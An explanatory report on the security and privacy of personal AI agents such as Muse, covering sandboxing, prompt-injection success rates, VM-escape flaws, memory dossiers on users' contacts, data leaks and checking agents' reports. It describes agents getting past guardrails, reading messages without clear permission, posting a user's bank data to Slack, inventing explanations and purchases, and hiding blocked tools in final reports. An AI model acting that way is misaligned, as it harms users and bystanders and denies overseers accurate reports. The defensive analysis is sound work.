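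| Layer | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate virtual machine | A hijacked agent reaching other users' data | Harm to its own user; flaws in the software that separates the machines |
| Isolated cell | The agent switching off its own safety checks | Damage to the files inside the cell |
| Hidden credentials | Theft of passwords and card numbers | Misuse of an account that the agent may already use |
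| Independent classifiers | Attacks they recognise | Attacks they don't recognise |
| Sentinel | Outside contact that nobody has permitted | A harmful action within the permissions granted |

The gap in the bottom row is the hardest to close, because an agent with permission to send email can send a damaging message without knowing the account's password.

Vellum describes one measure that narrows this gap. When a process in the cell has read untrusted content, Sentinel marks it as tainted, and the process then needs the user's approval to use the network. Applied strictly, this would interrupt almost every task that involves a website. Axios reports that Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed if the user has already authorised them, so the measure presumably has exceptions, which attackers would look for.

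Permissions can also cover more than users realise. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) includes a Meta employee's account of Muse reminding her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she hadn't connected to Muse. Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, to test whether Muse could read such messages when asked. On an Android phone, it read them from the notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools. In both cases, it bypassed Meta's own connectors and used permissions from the initial setup.

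A Meta spokesperson called the cases Reuters raised "isolated incidents" and said Muse accesses other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Another employee, however, had found the Android notification permission switched on by default. Because the testers asked Muse to read the messages, their results show that it could do so, but not how often it did so unprompted. A user who lets an assistant read notifications gives it access to some of the content of nearly every app on the phone.

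### Faults before and after the launch

Meta's employees found problems before the public could use Muse. Internal posts from launch week, which Paul described at the time, were mixed. One employee was so pleased with Muse's holiday planning that they called it "the third participant" on their honeymoon. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, complained that Muse kept logging him out. Another post described an agent that was asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party and got around its guardrails, exposing someone's personal iCloud photos. This apparently happened because the agent was too persistent with a harmless request, with no attacker involved.

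Engineers also found ways out of the virtual machine itself. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that at least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. Work to fix the flaws and harden the service began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch. Teams reduced the number of internal services that agents could reach and restricted the network addresses available to the machines that host them.

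A source at Meta told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" and that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. Meta replied that it was "proud of the work we've done to make it safe, secure and private". An internal post by Meta executives confirms the sudden rise in reported escapes and the rush to respond, but the prediction of a breach comes from one anonymous person. As Koebler notes, a security push before a large launch isn't unusual in itself.

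Outsiders have found further flaws since September, each in a different part of the system:

- The security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware already running on a Mac could capture the token that controls the user's Muse, according to Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*. He used a compromised session to find the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the Mac app within a day.
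- Another researcher reported a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. Meta strengthened its safety warning afterwards, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026).
- In November, researchers described a chain of flaws through which a single malicious web page could expose private chats, as reported by Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*.

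Wardle's discovery shows that isolating a machine in a data centre does little against someone who has stolen the user's means of controlling it, because the attacker's commands arrive through the same channel as the user's.

Meta pays people who report such flaws. It ran a private bug bounty programme before the launch and opened it to everyone on launch day. The maximum reward is $300,000, which Koebler reports is for escaping the virtual machine. A successful prompt injection that affects one user can earn up to $130,000, according to Sheasha. The higher reward for an escape makes sense because it could expose many people at once. A bounty gives researchers a reason to report a flaw rather than sell it, but Meta can't tell from the number of reports how many flaws remain.

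### Checking links and containing persistent agents

Even an agent that only reads web pages can leak information, because opening a page sends the site the full address requested, and that address can contain private data. The user may never see the request if the agent loads an image or preview in the background.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. A trusted site may automatically forward the visitor to an untrusted one, and strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address appears in an independent index of public web pages, which a crawler compiles without access to anyone's conversations. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise, the agent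 looks for another source or the user sees a warning.

Osteria Blu's menu would probably pass this check, but a link to cancel the user's booking wouldn't, because it contains a code unique to that customer. The user would then get a warning about a legitimate link. OpenAI says the check covers only leaks through the address. It doesn't establish that the page is truthful or free of hostile instructions.

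OpenAI's persistent agents need broader protection because they can send messages and change files as well as open links. They also process far more outside content than an assistant that opens a few links in one chat, which gives attackers more opportunities. OpenAI protects these agents with a combination of trusted control services, an automated reviewer and restrictions on what the agent's computer can reach. The link check applies a fixed rule to one narrow question, so its guarantee is easy to state and test. An automated reviewer can assess almost any action, including one that no rule covers, but its judgements will sometimes be wrong.

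### Why a low success rate isn't enough

Developers measure resistance by placing hostile instructions in test pages and counting how often the model ignores them. In July 2025, OpenAI published these results for ChatGPT agent:

| Test | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or attempted data theft, text browser | 99.5% |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% |
| Theft of data already in the context window, visual browser | 78% |
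| Theft of data the agent would first have to fetch, visual browser | 67% |

An earlier product, Operator, scored slightly higher on both kinds of theft in the visual browser when it ran on o3, at 80% and 75%. All these figures describe the model alone, without the filters, confirmations and other protections around it, and both products are no longer available. The figures still show why averages can mislead, since the same model could look nearly immune in one test and fail a third of the time in another.

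Newer models still have this problem. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that Muse Spark, the model family behind Muse, is susceptible to adaptive prompt injection when it works as an agent, as are many competing models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and changes approach. A high score against a fixed set of old attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of resistance to new ones.

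Even a very low success rate adds up. If each attempt succeeds with probability a, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

If we make the simplifying assumption that attempts are independent, a model that resists 99.5% of attacks is more likely than not to withstand a hundred attempts, but almost certain to fail at least once in a thousand. The attacker needs only one success and can keep trying with little effort. In practice, repeating an attack that the model reliably ignores achieves nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than this estimate.

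Most web pages contain no attack, so an individual user's risk is much lower than the table might suggest. But the company that runs the assistant has to deal with attacks on all its users. Suppose a million people use an assistant that reads 20 pages a day for each of them, and one page in 100,000 is hostile. The assistant would encounter 200 attacks a day, and if 0.5% succeed, the company should expect one hijacked agent a day.

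Using several layers of defence can greatly reduce the rate of successful attacks. If 5% of attacks work on the model, a classifier misses 10% of those, and the network controls let through 10% of what remains, only 0.05% succeed overall (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1). But this multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. A classifier that is itself a language model may well fail on the same text as the main model. A network rule in ordinary code doesn't process the text, so it adds a different kind of protection.

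### Practical choices for developers and users

Since some attacks and errors will get through, the most dependable precaution is to give the assistant as little access as the task allows. An assistant booking dinner for Friday needs to read that day's calendar, but not to edit it or open the user's email. Muse's users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios. Email access needs particular care because password-reset links sent to the inbox can give access to the user's other accounts.

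Credentials should stop working when the task ends. NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* recommends that companies record each job's purpose, tools and duration, issue credentials for that job alone, replace them frequently and be able to cancel them at any time. The agent gets only some of its user's permissions. Individual users can approximate this by disconnecting a service, such as a bank account, after a task, so that an attacker who later hijacks the assistant can't use that connection.

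A separate account limits the damage in a similar way. The user could have an email address solely for bookings and a payment card with a $150 limit. A successful attack on the restaurant errand would then expose some reservations and at most $150, but not the user's main inbox or savings. This arrangement is less convenient, because confirmations sent to the second address won't appear in the user's usual inbox unless a rule forwards them.

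Limits on quantity catch mistakes that look harmless one at a time. The harness could allow one deposit per dinner, five outgoing emails an hour and ten deletions a day, then stop and ask the user. With that deletion limit, the OpenClaw agent in Summer Yue's inbox would have stopped after deleting ten emails instead of more than 200.

Backups make the remaining damage easier to repair if the agent can't change or delete them. They should cover the assistant's notes as well as the user's files, and include versions old enough to predate a planted memory. The user should test them by restoring a few items before relying on them. Backups can't undo the disclosure of information, such as a home address in a sent email, so sending needs tighter limits than most other actions.

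## Protecting personal data held in memory

Many disclosures of personal data involve no attacker. An assistant can send accurate information to the wrong person, or keep information that its user thinks has been deleted. The damage depends on what the memory contains, which is usually more than the user realises.

### Why memory is so revealing

Information about a person's spending, illnesses and quarrels is split among their bank, doctor and friends, and hardly anyone has all of it. An assistant with connectors to email, a calendar and a bank account brings it together. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop held that March, adds that people tell chatbots things they would never type into a search box, such as doubts about a career or trouble in a relationship.

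An assistant can also infer new information by combining records. Suppose a user's calendar has an unlabelled appointment every second Tuesday, their bank account shows a payment to a clinic on the same days, and an email asks their manager for those afternoons off. The user has never mentioned fertility treatment, but the assistant could guess it and save the guess to memory. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, says that systems infer things "correctly or incorrectly, both concerning for different reasons". A correct guess exposes a secret, while a wrong one leaves a false record that the user doesn't know about and so can't dispute.

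### Muse's pages on people

In early October 2026, two American magazines described how Muse builds such records. WIRED's report relied on prompts that Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, had extracted from the product. Hutchinson (2026) wrote about that report on 4 October in *Meta’s Muse AI collects private user data*. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) followed two days later with its own analysis of Muse's instructions, which users can open in the product's file browser.

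The instructions call for "a page for every person in the user's life", according to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), which summarises WIRED's findings. That includes family, partners, friends, colleagues and people the user merely follows. Each page has six headings. An invented page on Priya, one of the dinner guests, might look like this:

| Heading | Content |
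|---|---|
| Facts | Lives across town, works as a nurse, doesn't eat meat |
| History | Quarrelled with the user about a holiday in May, since made up |
| The relationship | Close, though the user usually gets in touch first |
| In common | Old films |
| Open threads | Waiting to hear about a flat |
| Strengthening | Ask about the flat on Friday |

Muse updates the pages every hour from the chats, messages and emails it has read. TIME found that the pages also cover how people met, what they argue about, and the "tensions and alliances" within a group of friends. Muse keeps a similar file on the user, including goals the user has "not said out loud" and the kinds of prompt that work best. One example in the instructions reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." The agent analyses the day's conversations each night.

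Meta's instructions show what it wants Muse to record, but not how full or accurate a typical page is. Meta also tells Muse to rely on evidence and to treat an invented detail as worse than a blank. This is a real safeguard against false claims about Priya, but it doesn't prevent Muse from keeping an accurate account of her quarrel in May.

Priya may never have used Muse or agreed to Meta's terms. If the other four guests have Muse, there could be five pages on her, each drawn from a different person's inbox. TIME put the number of users at 4 million, so if each had pages on 50 people, Meta's machines would hold 200 million pages. Meta says no agent can reach another user's virtual machine, which should keep Priya's five pages from being combined.

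Meta didn't dispute TIME's findings. A spokesperson said Muse remembers what matters to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be helpful. The company also says the data doesn't go to its advertising system, users decide how much access Muse gets, and they can tell it to forget specific things. Meta plans to offer encryption that would keep even the company from reading the data, but it had not yet released this feature when TIME published its article.

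This defence has some merit. People have long kept address books and birthday lists, and an assistant that knows Priya doesn't eat meat will book a better dinner. But the choice Meta describes belongs to the user, not to Priya. The user also doesn't choose which facts to share one by one, because connecting an inbox hands over years of other people's messages in one tap. Unlike a birthday list, the assistant's memory also updates itself every hour and assesses how close two friends are.

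The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, had objected before TIME's article appeared. *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, by EPIC lawyer Calli Schroeder, reports that many people suspect Muse is mainly a way to collect as much personal data as possible. It also warns that the word "agent" may suggest that Muse has a duty to act in the user's best interest, which it does not. A human agent, such as a lawyer, usually owes the client loyalty and confidentiality. A user who trusts Muse in the same way can rely only on Meta's policies.

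Schroeder had been blunter about Meta's earlier AI app, telling a reporter that "personalized" in a product description always means surveillance (remarks republished by EPIC, 2025). That goes too far, because a note about peanuts in a file on the user's own computer personalises the assistant without anyone watching. The charge fits Muse's defaults better. WIRED's testing in September found that Muse repeatedly urged people to connect email and bank accounts and had no setting to turn memory off completely, according to Zetik's *Meta's Muse Draws Privacy Criticism After 900,000 Downloads in 1 Week* (2026).

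### Lessons without names

Some of what Muse learns leaves the user's virtual machine (VM). According to its instructions, "Muse agents across many VMs teach each other through shared lessons." The agents must remove names and other identifying details before sharing a lesson. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product overall and doesn't pass them directly between machines. Both statements can be true if Meta collects the lessons and builds them into a later version for all users.

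Removing names doesn't necessarily make a person anonymous. If one person in 50 fits a certain description, and five such descriptions are independent of each other, the share of people who fit all five is

(1/50)⁵ = 1 in 312.5 million

In a country of about 340 million, that leaves roughly one person. A lesson that short messages work better after 10 pm identifies nobody, but one about a left-handed nurse who has twins, collects clocks and is leaving a small town in Ohio could identify the nurse to many people there.

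The agent decides what counts as identifying, and it will sometimes be wrong. If each of 4 million agents shared one lesson a night and one lesson in a thousand still identified somebody, 4,000 identifying lessons would be shared every night. These rates are invented, and Meta may check the lessons again before using them. Even a perfectly anonymous lesson can affect people. Knowing which nudges persuade users best could help Meta influence all of them without revealing anything about any individual.

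### Facts that reach the wrong audience

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow according to the norms under which people shared it. Whether a flow is proper depends on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Changing any one of these can turn a proper flow into a violation. For example, a restaurant may learn of a user's peanut allergy, but an employer perhaps shouldn't, and simply calling the allergy "private" or "public" doesn't explain why.

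| Flow | Does it fit the norms? |
|---|---|
| The allergy to Osteria Blu, so that the kitchen can cook safely | Yes |
| "One guest doesn't eat meat" to Osteria Blu | Yes, and Priya's name isn't needed |
| The allergy to all five guests, in the invitation | Probably harmless, but the user should decide |
| The allergy to the user's employer, in an expenses claim | No |
| Priya's quarrel with the user to anybody | No |

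A leak in October 2026 consisted almost entirely of an AI assistant sending a user's financial data to the wrong people. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, had connected his bank account to Grok Bot, an "AI teammate" from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. The bot posted a "monthly financial audit" under Mac's name to his company's executive Slack channel, giving his checking balance and itemising his spending, down to the septic tank drains for a home gym in a barn. When Mac confronted the bot, it apologised and offered to delete the post, but deleting it would not help with colleagues who had already read it.

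The same audit would have been useful as a private report to Mac. Ancell (2026) reports in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* that the leak happened after several agents had shared one cloud computer. According to 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls*, Musk had promoted bots for whole teams and links to bank accounts in a single post on 30 September. Each feature is reasonable alone, but together they expose one person's finances to software that communicates with a whole office.

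A harness could prevent many such leaks by labelling each piece of information with the people who may see it. Let Aᵢ be the permitted audience of the i-th item in a message and R the set of people who will receive the message. The harness sends it only if

R ⊆ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₘ

which means that every recipient must be in the permitted audience of every item. Mac's balance has an audience of one, so a message containing it couldn't go to the channel, however sensible the model thought the post was.

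The rule is strict enough to be inconvenient. If the calendar's label allows only the user to see its data, the assistant can't tell the guests that dinner is at 7:30, because it chose the time by reading the calendar. The user would have to approve sharing the time or add an exception to the label. Once a model has read the bank balance, ordinary code also can't reliably detect a paraphrase such as "money is tight this month". Keeping bank data out of any session that can post to Slack is cruder but more dependable.

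The second October leak involved chats that users had chosen to share through a link. Muse gave each link a long random code meant to keep strangers from guessing the address, but it put the code and the chat's title in the first part of the address, the site name. To open any page, a computer looks up the site name in the domain name system, the internet's phone book, and some companies collect those look-ups in searchable databases. The title and code would have stayed out of the look-ups if Muse had put them after the slash that follows the site name.

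Researchers at the security firm Claroc searched one of these databases and listed 6,800 Muse links. "It took one query," they wrote. Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, says they opened a few hundred. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* that the chats included loan applications, bank transactions and company revenue documents, and that Meta has since switched the feature off. The 6,800 links did not necessarily all lead to sensitive chats, and nobody has published the share that did.

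Sharing features had exposed users' chats before. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed shared chats from Grok and from Meta's earlier AI app, and quoted OpenAI's admission that a similar experiment made accidental sharing too easy. Users had agreed to share a chat with one recipient, but the design made it available to anyone online, outside the context they had agreed to.

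*CIMemories* (2025), a benchmark built on contextual integrity, measures how often models themselves reveal personal facts to the wrong audience, which these cases don't show. It gives a model a memory of more than 100 personal facts about an invented user, then sets tasks for which some facts are essential and others inappropriate. Leading models had violation rates of up to 69%, where a violation means revealing a fact that is inappropriate for the task. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% with one task to 9.6% with 40, and reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times.

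Leaks accumulate in this way because a single disclosure is enough to expose a fact. A model that seems to leak little in any one email can still disclose a good part of its user's memory over a year. In the benchmark, identical prompts led to different facts being revealed on different runs. Models with fewer violations were often less useful because they also withheld facts that the task required. GPT-5 is more than a year old and newer models may well leak less, but a developer should test them over many tasks before assuming so.

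### What deletion has to cover

If the user outgrows the peanut allergy, or wants no company to hold their health information, copies of the remark about cookies will already exist in several places.

| Copy | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The visible message | "I'm allergic to peanuts", in the April chat | Deleting the message or the chat |
| The stored entry | The note dated 14 April | Deleting the note |
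| Summaries and inferences | "Careful about ingredients", "probably carries an adrenaline pen" | Rebuilding them without the message |
| Logs and backups | Trajectories of every booking that used the note | Deletion or expiry after a fixed period |
| Training data | The April chat, if the company selected it | Removing it from the dataset, and retraining any model that learned from it |

The copies depend on each other. If the user deletes the note but leaves the message, a background process that rereads old chats can write the note again. Deleting the message but not the summary leaves the fact without its source, which makes it harder to find and check. Software can delete a fact thoroughly only if every summary and inference lists the messages it came from, which is another use for the source field in a memory entry.

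HabitusMem's retracted entries hide a fact without erasing it. That works when a user no longer loves modernist architecture, but someone who wants an assistant to forget a miscarriage probably doesn't want a permanent entry reading "do not mention the miscarriage".

TIME found that Muse's "forget" command doesn't necessarily erase the message in which the user shared the information, and Muse's instructions appear to forbid it from pointing this out or calling it a failure. There are defensible reasons for keeping a chat intact, such as letting the user reread it, but no good reason to hide this from users, who could delete the message themselves if they knew it was still there.

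ChatGPT may store one fact in several places, so correcting the memory summary doesn't remove every copy. Telling ChatGPT not to mention something again is closer to hiding it than erasing it. According to OpenAI's help pages in 2025, deleting a chat left any saved memory from it in place, and the company might keep a log of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

A legal claim to users' data can prevent a company from keeping a promise to delete it within 30 days. In May 2025, an American court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had removed. The obligation to keep new logs ended that September.

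Deletion is simplest when memory is stored in plain text files. A user of Claude Code can open the memory directory, delete a line about peanuts and see that it is gone. But records of past sessions may still contain the original remark, and the model has already received the deleted line in every session that loaded the file.

Even if the company deletes all the data it holds, traces may remain elsewhere. After Meta suspended Muse's sharing feature, 40 shared pages that testers tried no longer opened, but their addresses were still in the look-up records, according to Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026). If a page's address includes a title such as "loan application draft", a stranger can learn something from it without opening the page. Osteria Blu also keeps its own copy of the booking form.

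Personal data is hardest to remove once it has been used to train a model. A model doesn't store a chat in one place, so the only sure way to undo the chat's influence is to retrain the model without it. Machine unlearning methods need less computation and aim to remove the effect of certain examples, but it is difficult to prove that they have worked. Meta uses interactions with Muse for training unless the user turns off a setting called "Help improve our AI models", and says it sanitises the data first. Turning the setting off on the first day is far more effective than asking for deletion later.

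People may also have read the chats by then. According to Fortune (2025), contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's earlier chatbots told Business Insider that they saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. The workers also said that such unredacted data was more common in Meta's projects than in other clients' projects.

Users can test a "forget" control in a few minutes. After deleting a saved peanut allergy, for example, they can start a new chat and ask whether they have any allergies, then ask for a snack recipe and see whether it avoids peanuts. Muse users can also export their files and search them for any mention of the allergy. If it turns up, the deletion failed, but the logs may still contain it even if these checks find nothing.

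### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about them, whether or not they are customers of the company that holds it. They can ask for a copy, have mistakes corrected and, in many circumstances, have the data erased. The company normally has one month to respond. In a 2017 case about an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's script, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that personal data can also include opinions and assessments about a person. An inference in an assistant's memory, such as "usually waits for the user to get in touch", would therefore fall under the regulation.

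Health data has stronger legal protection than most personal data, and a company generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process it. A passing remark about peanuts is weak evidence that a user consents to a permanent health record. Asking the user once whether to keep the note would establish whether they consent, but it would not provide consent from a guest whose illness is mentioned in an email.

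The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activities, so a private person who keeps notes about friends is exempt. But the exemption doesn't extend to a company that provides the means for keeping them. The company may have to tell Priya that it holds data about her, unless this would take disproportionate effort, and she could ask to see it.

Granting that request would be difficult. The page on Priya may quote the user's private messages, and her right of access mustn't harm other people's rights. To find every page about her, the company would also have to search all its users' memories, which isolated machines and encryption are designed to prevent. Better protection for users could therefore make it impossible to honour the rights of the people around them. The best solution is to record less about those people. For Friday's dinner, the assistant only needs to record that one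 guest doesn't eat meat, without a name, and it can delete that note on Saturday.

Much of this is still theoretical for the newest products, since neither Muse nor dots was available in the EU at launch. In the US, people's rights depend heavily on their state. California's privacy law lets residents see, correct and delete personal information held by larger companies, and it counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information. But the right to delete covers information that a company collected *from* the person making the request. If Muse got its information about Priya from her friend's inbox, Meta could argue that this right doesn't apply to Priya's page.

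### Taking a memory elsewhere

Both the GDPR and California's law also let people take their data to another company, but Stanford HAI observes that the technology to make this meaningful doesn't yet exist at scale. A user who leaves ChatGPT after two years can export their conversations, but a rival assistant then has to work out their preferences again. The workshop, which Stanford organised with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud business, proposed separating memory from the assistant. The user would control a single store of memory, and any assistant would have to request the data it needs from that store.

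For the dinner, a booking assistant would request dietary constraints and present a token showing what the user has allowed it to see. A policy service would check the token. A component called the context router would then select the relevant entries, remove unrelated fields and return "allergic to peanuts, stated by the user in April", leaving the bank balance in the store. A permanent log would record which assistant read which entry and when, and the user could withdraw access at any time. The design also keeps what the user stated separate from what a model inferred, so that a guess about fertility treatment can't be mistaken for a fact.

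If users kept their personal data in a store separate from any one assistant, they could change assistants more easily, which would give companies more reason to treat them well. Users could also correct an error in one place. The store could limit what each assistant receives, so an assistant given only a user's allergy, for example, couldn't post their bank balance to Slack.

A single store is, however, a more attractive target for thieves than any one app's memory, and the workshop's report acknowledges that a mistake in it could spread to every service that reads it. The router can also withhold information that a task needs. If it withholds the note about non-refundable deposits from a booking, the user loses $120. Most existing memory systems also send entries to a large outside model to summarise and filter them, so the data may leave the user's control before any sharing rule applies.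 The report recommends smaller models that run on the user's own device, but these still need further training for this work.

Withdrawing access only stops future reading. Once the booking assistant has received information about the allergy, the memory store cannot delete it from the assistant. Portability also creates a risk of pressure, since a landlord or insurer could easily ask an applicant to share a complete memory in a standard format. Fine-grained permissions give applicants little protection if they would lose the flat by refusing.

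Commercial incentives are another obstacle. The companies with the most detailed memories of their users gain the most from keeping them locked in, and earlier attempts at user-controlled stores, known as pods, attracted few people because running one was a chore. A portable memory would have to be easier to use than built-in memory, and companies would have to agree on a common format, perhaps under legal pressure. That format would also have to deal with other people's information. When the user moves to a new assistant, the page on Priya could move too, and a second company would then hold a record of the quarrel in May.

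## Checking finished work and assigning responsibility

Most users learn what an assistant has done only from the message it writes at the end. For the dinner, this might read "You're booked at Osteria Blu on Friday at 7:30, and I've paid the $120 deposit." The user can't tell from this message whether the booking was made or what else the assistant did.

### Why the final message is weak evidence

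The model writes its final message by continuing the text in its context window, so the message will repeat any error that compaction has introduced. Training can add to the problem if a grader rewards reports of success without inspecting the work, because this teaches the model to report success. The model can make a false report without planning to mislead anyone, and its reasoning beforehand may contain only an intention to summarise.

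The value of a report of success depends on what the assistant writes when it fails. Let s be the share of tasks it completes and f the chance that it reports success after a failure. If it always reports its successes, then

P(task done, given a report of success) = s / [s + (1 − s) · f]

For an assistant that completes 90% of its tasks, the results are:

| Chance of reporting success after a failure | Chance that a reported success is real |
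|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 5% | 99.4% |

In the first row, the message tells the user nothing, because 90% of tasks succeed anyway.

Developers have begun to test how honestly models report failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test called Broken Search Tool, in which the model receives a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge this in its final message 77.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Elsewhere the card puts the gap at only a factor of ten. OpenAI updated some of its tests after first publishing the card, which may explain the difference. A second test, Coding Deception, looks for misleading claims in the final message, such as that the model has checked its work or is still working in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims about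 four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests in November 2026, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test for such omissions, called Blocker Deception. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

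An instruction is an easy remedy, but it protects only users of products that include it. OpenAI ran its earlier honesty tests without the standing instructions that its own products use to discourage misleading reports. The results may therefore be too pessimistic for ChatGPT users, and more accurate for users of another company's assistant that runs on the same model without such instructions.

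Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar test scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested. But this probably doesn't explain the omissions, because a model that recognised a test of honesty would presumably mention the obstacle.

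Omissions are harder for a user to notice than false statements. Suppose Osteria Blu's allergen page wouldn't load and the assistant wrote "I found no peanut dishes on the menu". The sentence is true, but it leaves out the failed page load, which would have made the user ring the restaurant. The harness can attach its own list of failed tool calls to the final message, so the user doesn't depend on the model to mention them.

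### Checking the dinner

A proper check uses evidence that the assistant didn't write. The user should make it by Wednesday, while the deposit is still refundable.

| What to check | Where to look | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| The booking | The restaurant, by phone or through its own website | No booking, the wrong Friday, or no note of the allergy |
| The payment | The bank or card account | Two deposits, a different amount, or an unfamiliar payee |
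| The messages | The sent folder and the text of the booking form | A guest received the wrong time, or the restaurant received private details |
| Anything else that changed | Calendar, files, saved notes, permissions and scheduled tasks | A change that nobody requested |

To check the booking, the user should find the restaurant's number independently, call, and ask an open question such as "What do you have under my name?", because staff who hear "Six people at 7:30, with a peanut allergy?" may just agree. A confirmation email from the restaurant is good evidence if the user opens it, but the assistant's summary of that email has the same weakness as its final message. The user may need to check the bank statement again a few days later, because a pending charge can change or disappear.

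The last row takes the most thought because the user doesn't know what to look for. If the assistant had been checking Lucia every hour for a cancellation, that task might still be running and could lead to a second booking. A good place to start is a list of everything that has changed since the request, including tasks scheduled for later.

OpenAI has measured unrequested actions in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items made mistakes easy. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of cases, and in 4.3% when it had a policy on when to ask for approval. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 38.0% to 7.4%. These scenarios were deliberately difficult, so ordinary errands should go wrong less often.

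Long-running assistants need more checking. OpenAI gave its dots a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, and often changed what the dot was allowed to do without telling it directly. It found no severe violations, but it found moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. A dot that has worked for the same person for months will have had many more opportunities to mix up tasks.

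For a routine task, a random check is often enough, since users won't phone every restaurant. If 10% of an assistant's bookings contain a certain fault and the user checks one booking in five, the chance of finding the fault is 2% per booking and 64% over 50 bookings. That is acceptable for a missing calendar entry. An allergy is worth a phone call every time, because a fault first found at the fiftieth dinner has already affected several others.

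A second assistant can do some of this work, provided it has read-only access to the booking and the bank account. If it receives only the first assistant's message, it can judge whether the message is plausible but not whether it is true.

### The notification from Muse

An assistant's account of its own behaviour is also weak evidence after something has gone wrong. In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, was messaging his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles, about the new iPhones. Moments later, Muse sent Aten a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to prepare research. It also flagged a message from Aten's editor about a Monday deadline.

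Aten hadn't asked Muse to do this. He wrote that he "never gave it permission to read my messages" and remembered explicitly refusing access, as quoted in TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*. When he questioned Muse, it answered that it had read his notifications, but this explanation turned out to be unreliable.

Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, told TechCrunch that the company did not believe Muse had read the messages without Aten's consent.

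The software developer Manton Reece then tested how an app might get at the messages, as he describes in *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026). He added code to his own Mac app to open the database where Apple's Messages app stores conversations. The operating system blocked it because the app didn't have a permission called Full Disk Access. When he tried to reach the database through another program that might have this permission, the Mac displayed a prompt that Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse had made up its first explanation, but that Meta was probably right about the permission.

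His test is good evidence that an app can't open the database unless someone has granted access. It doesn't show which permissions were active on Aten's computer that day, or whether Aten had granted one during the setup without understanding what it covered. Muse could also have read the messages without opening the database, since it read Signal messages from screenshots in Reuters' later test. Aten and Meta could both be accurately describing what they know if he refused one permission and Muse used another.

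The false explanation made the dispute much harder to settle. Muse may have produced it, like the OpenClaw agent's apology, without any record of what had happened. According to *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026), the Meta employees' posts that Reuters reported in November also described Muse inventing purchases. If an assistant mentions a purchase that may not have happened, the user should check their bank account before asking the assistant about it.

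### What a useful record contains

With a proper record, Aten could have looked up which permission Muse used and when somebody granted it. The harness should write this record from the tool calls and their results, and store it where the agent can't change it. For the deposit, it might contain:

| Part of the record | Entry | What it helps with |
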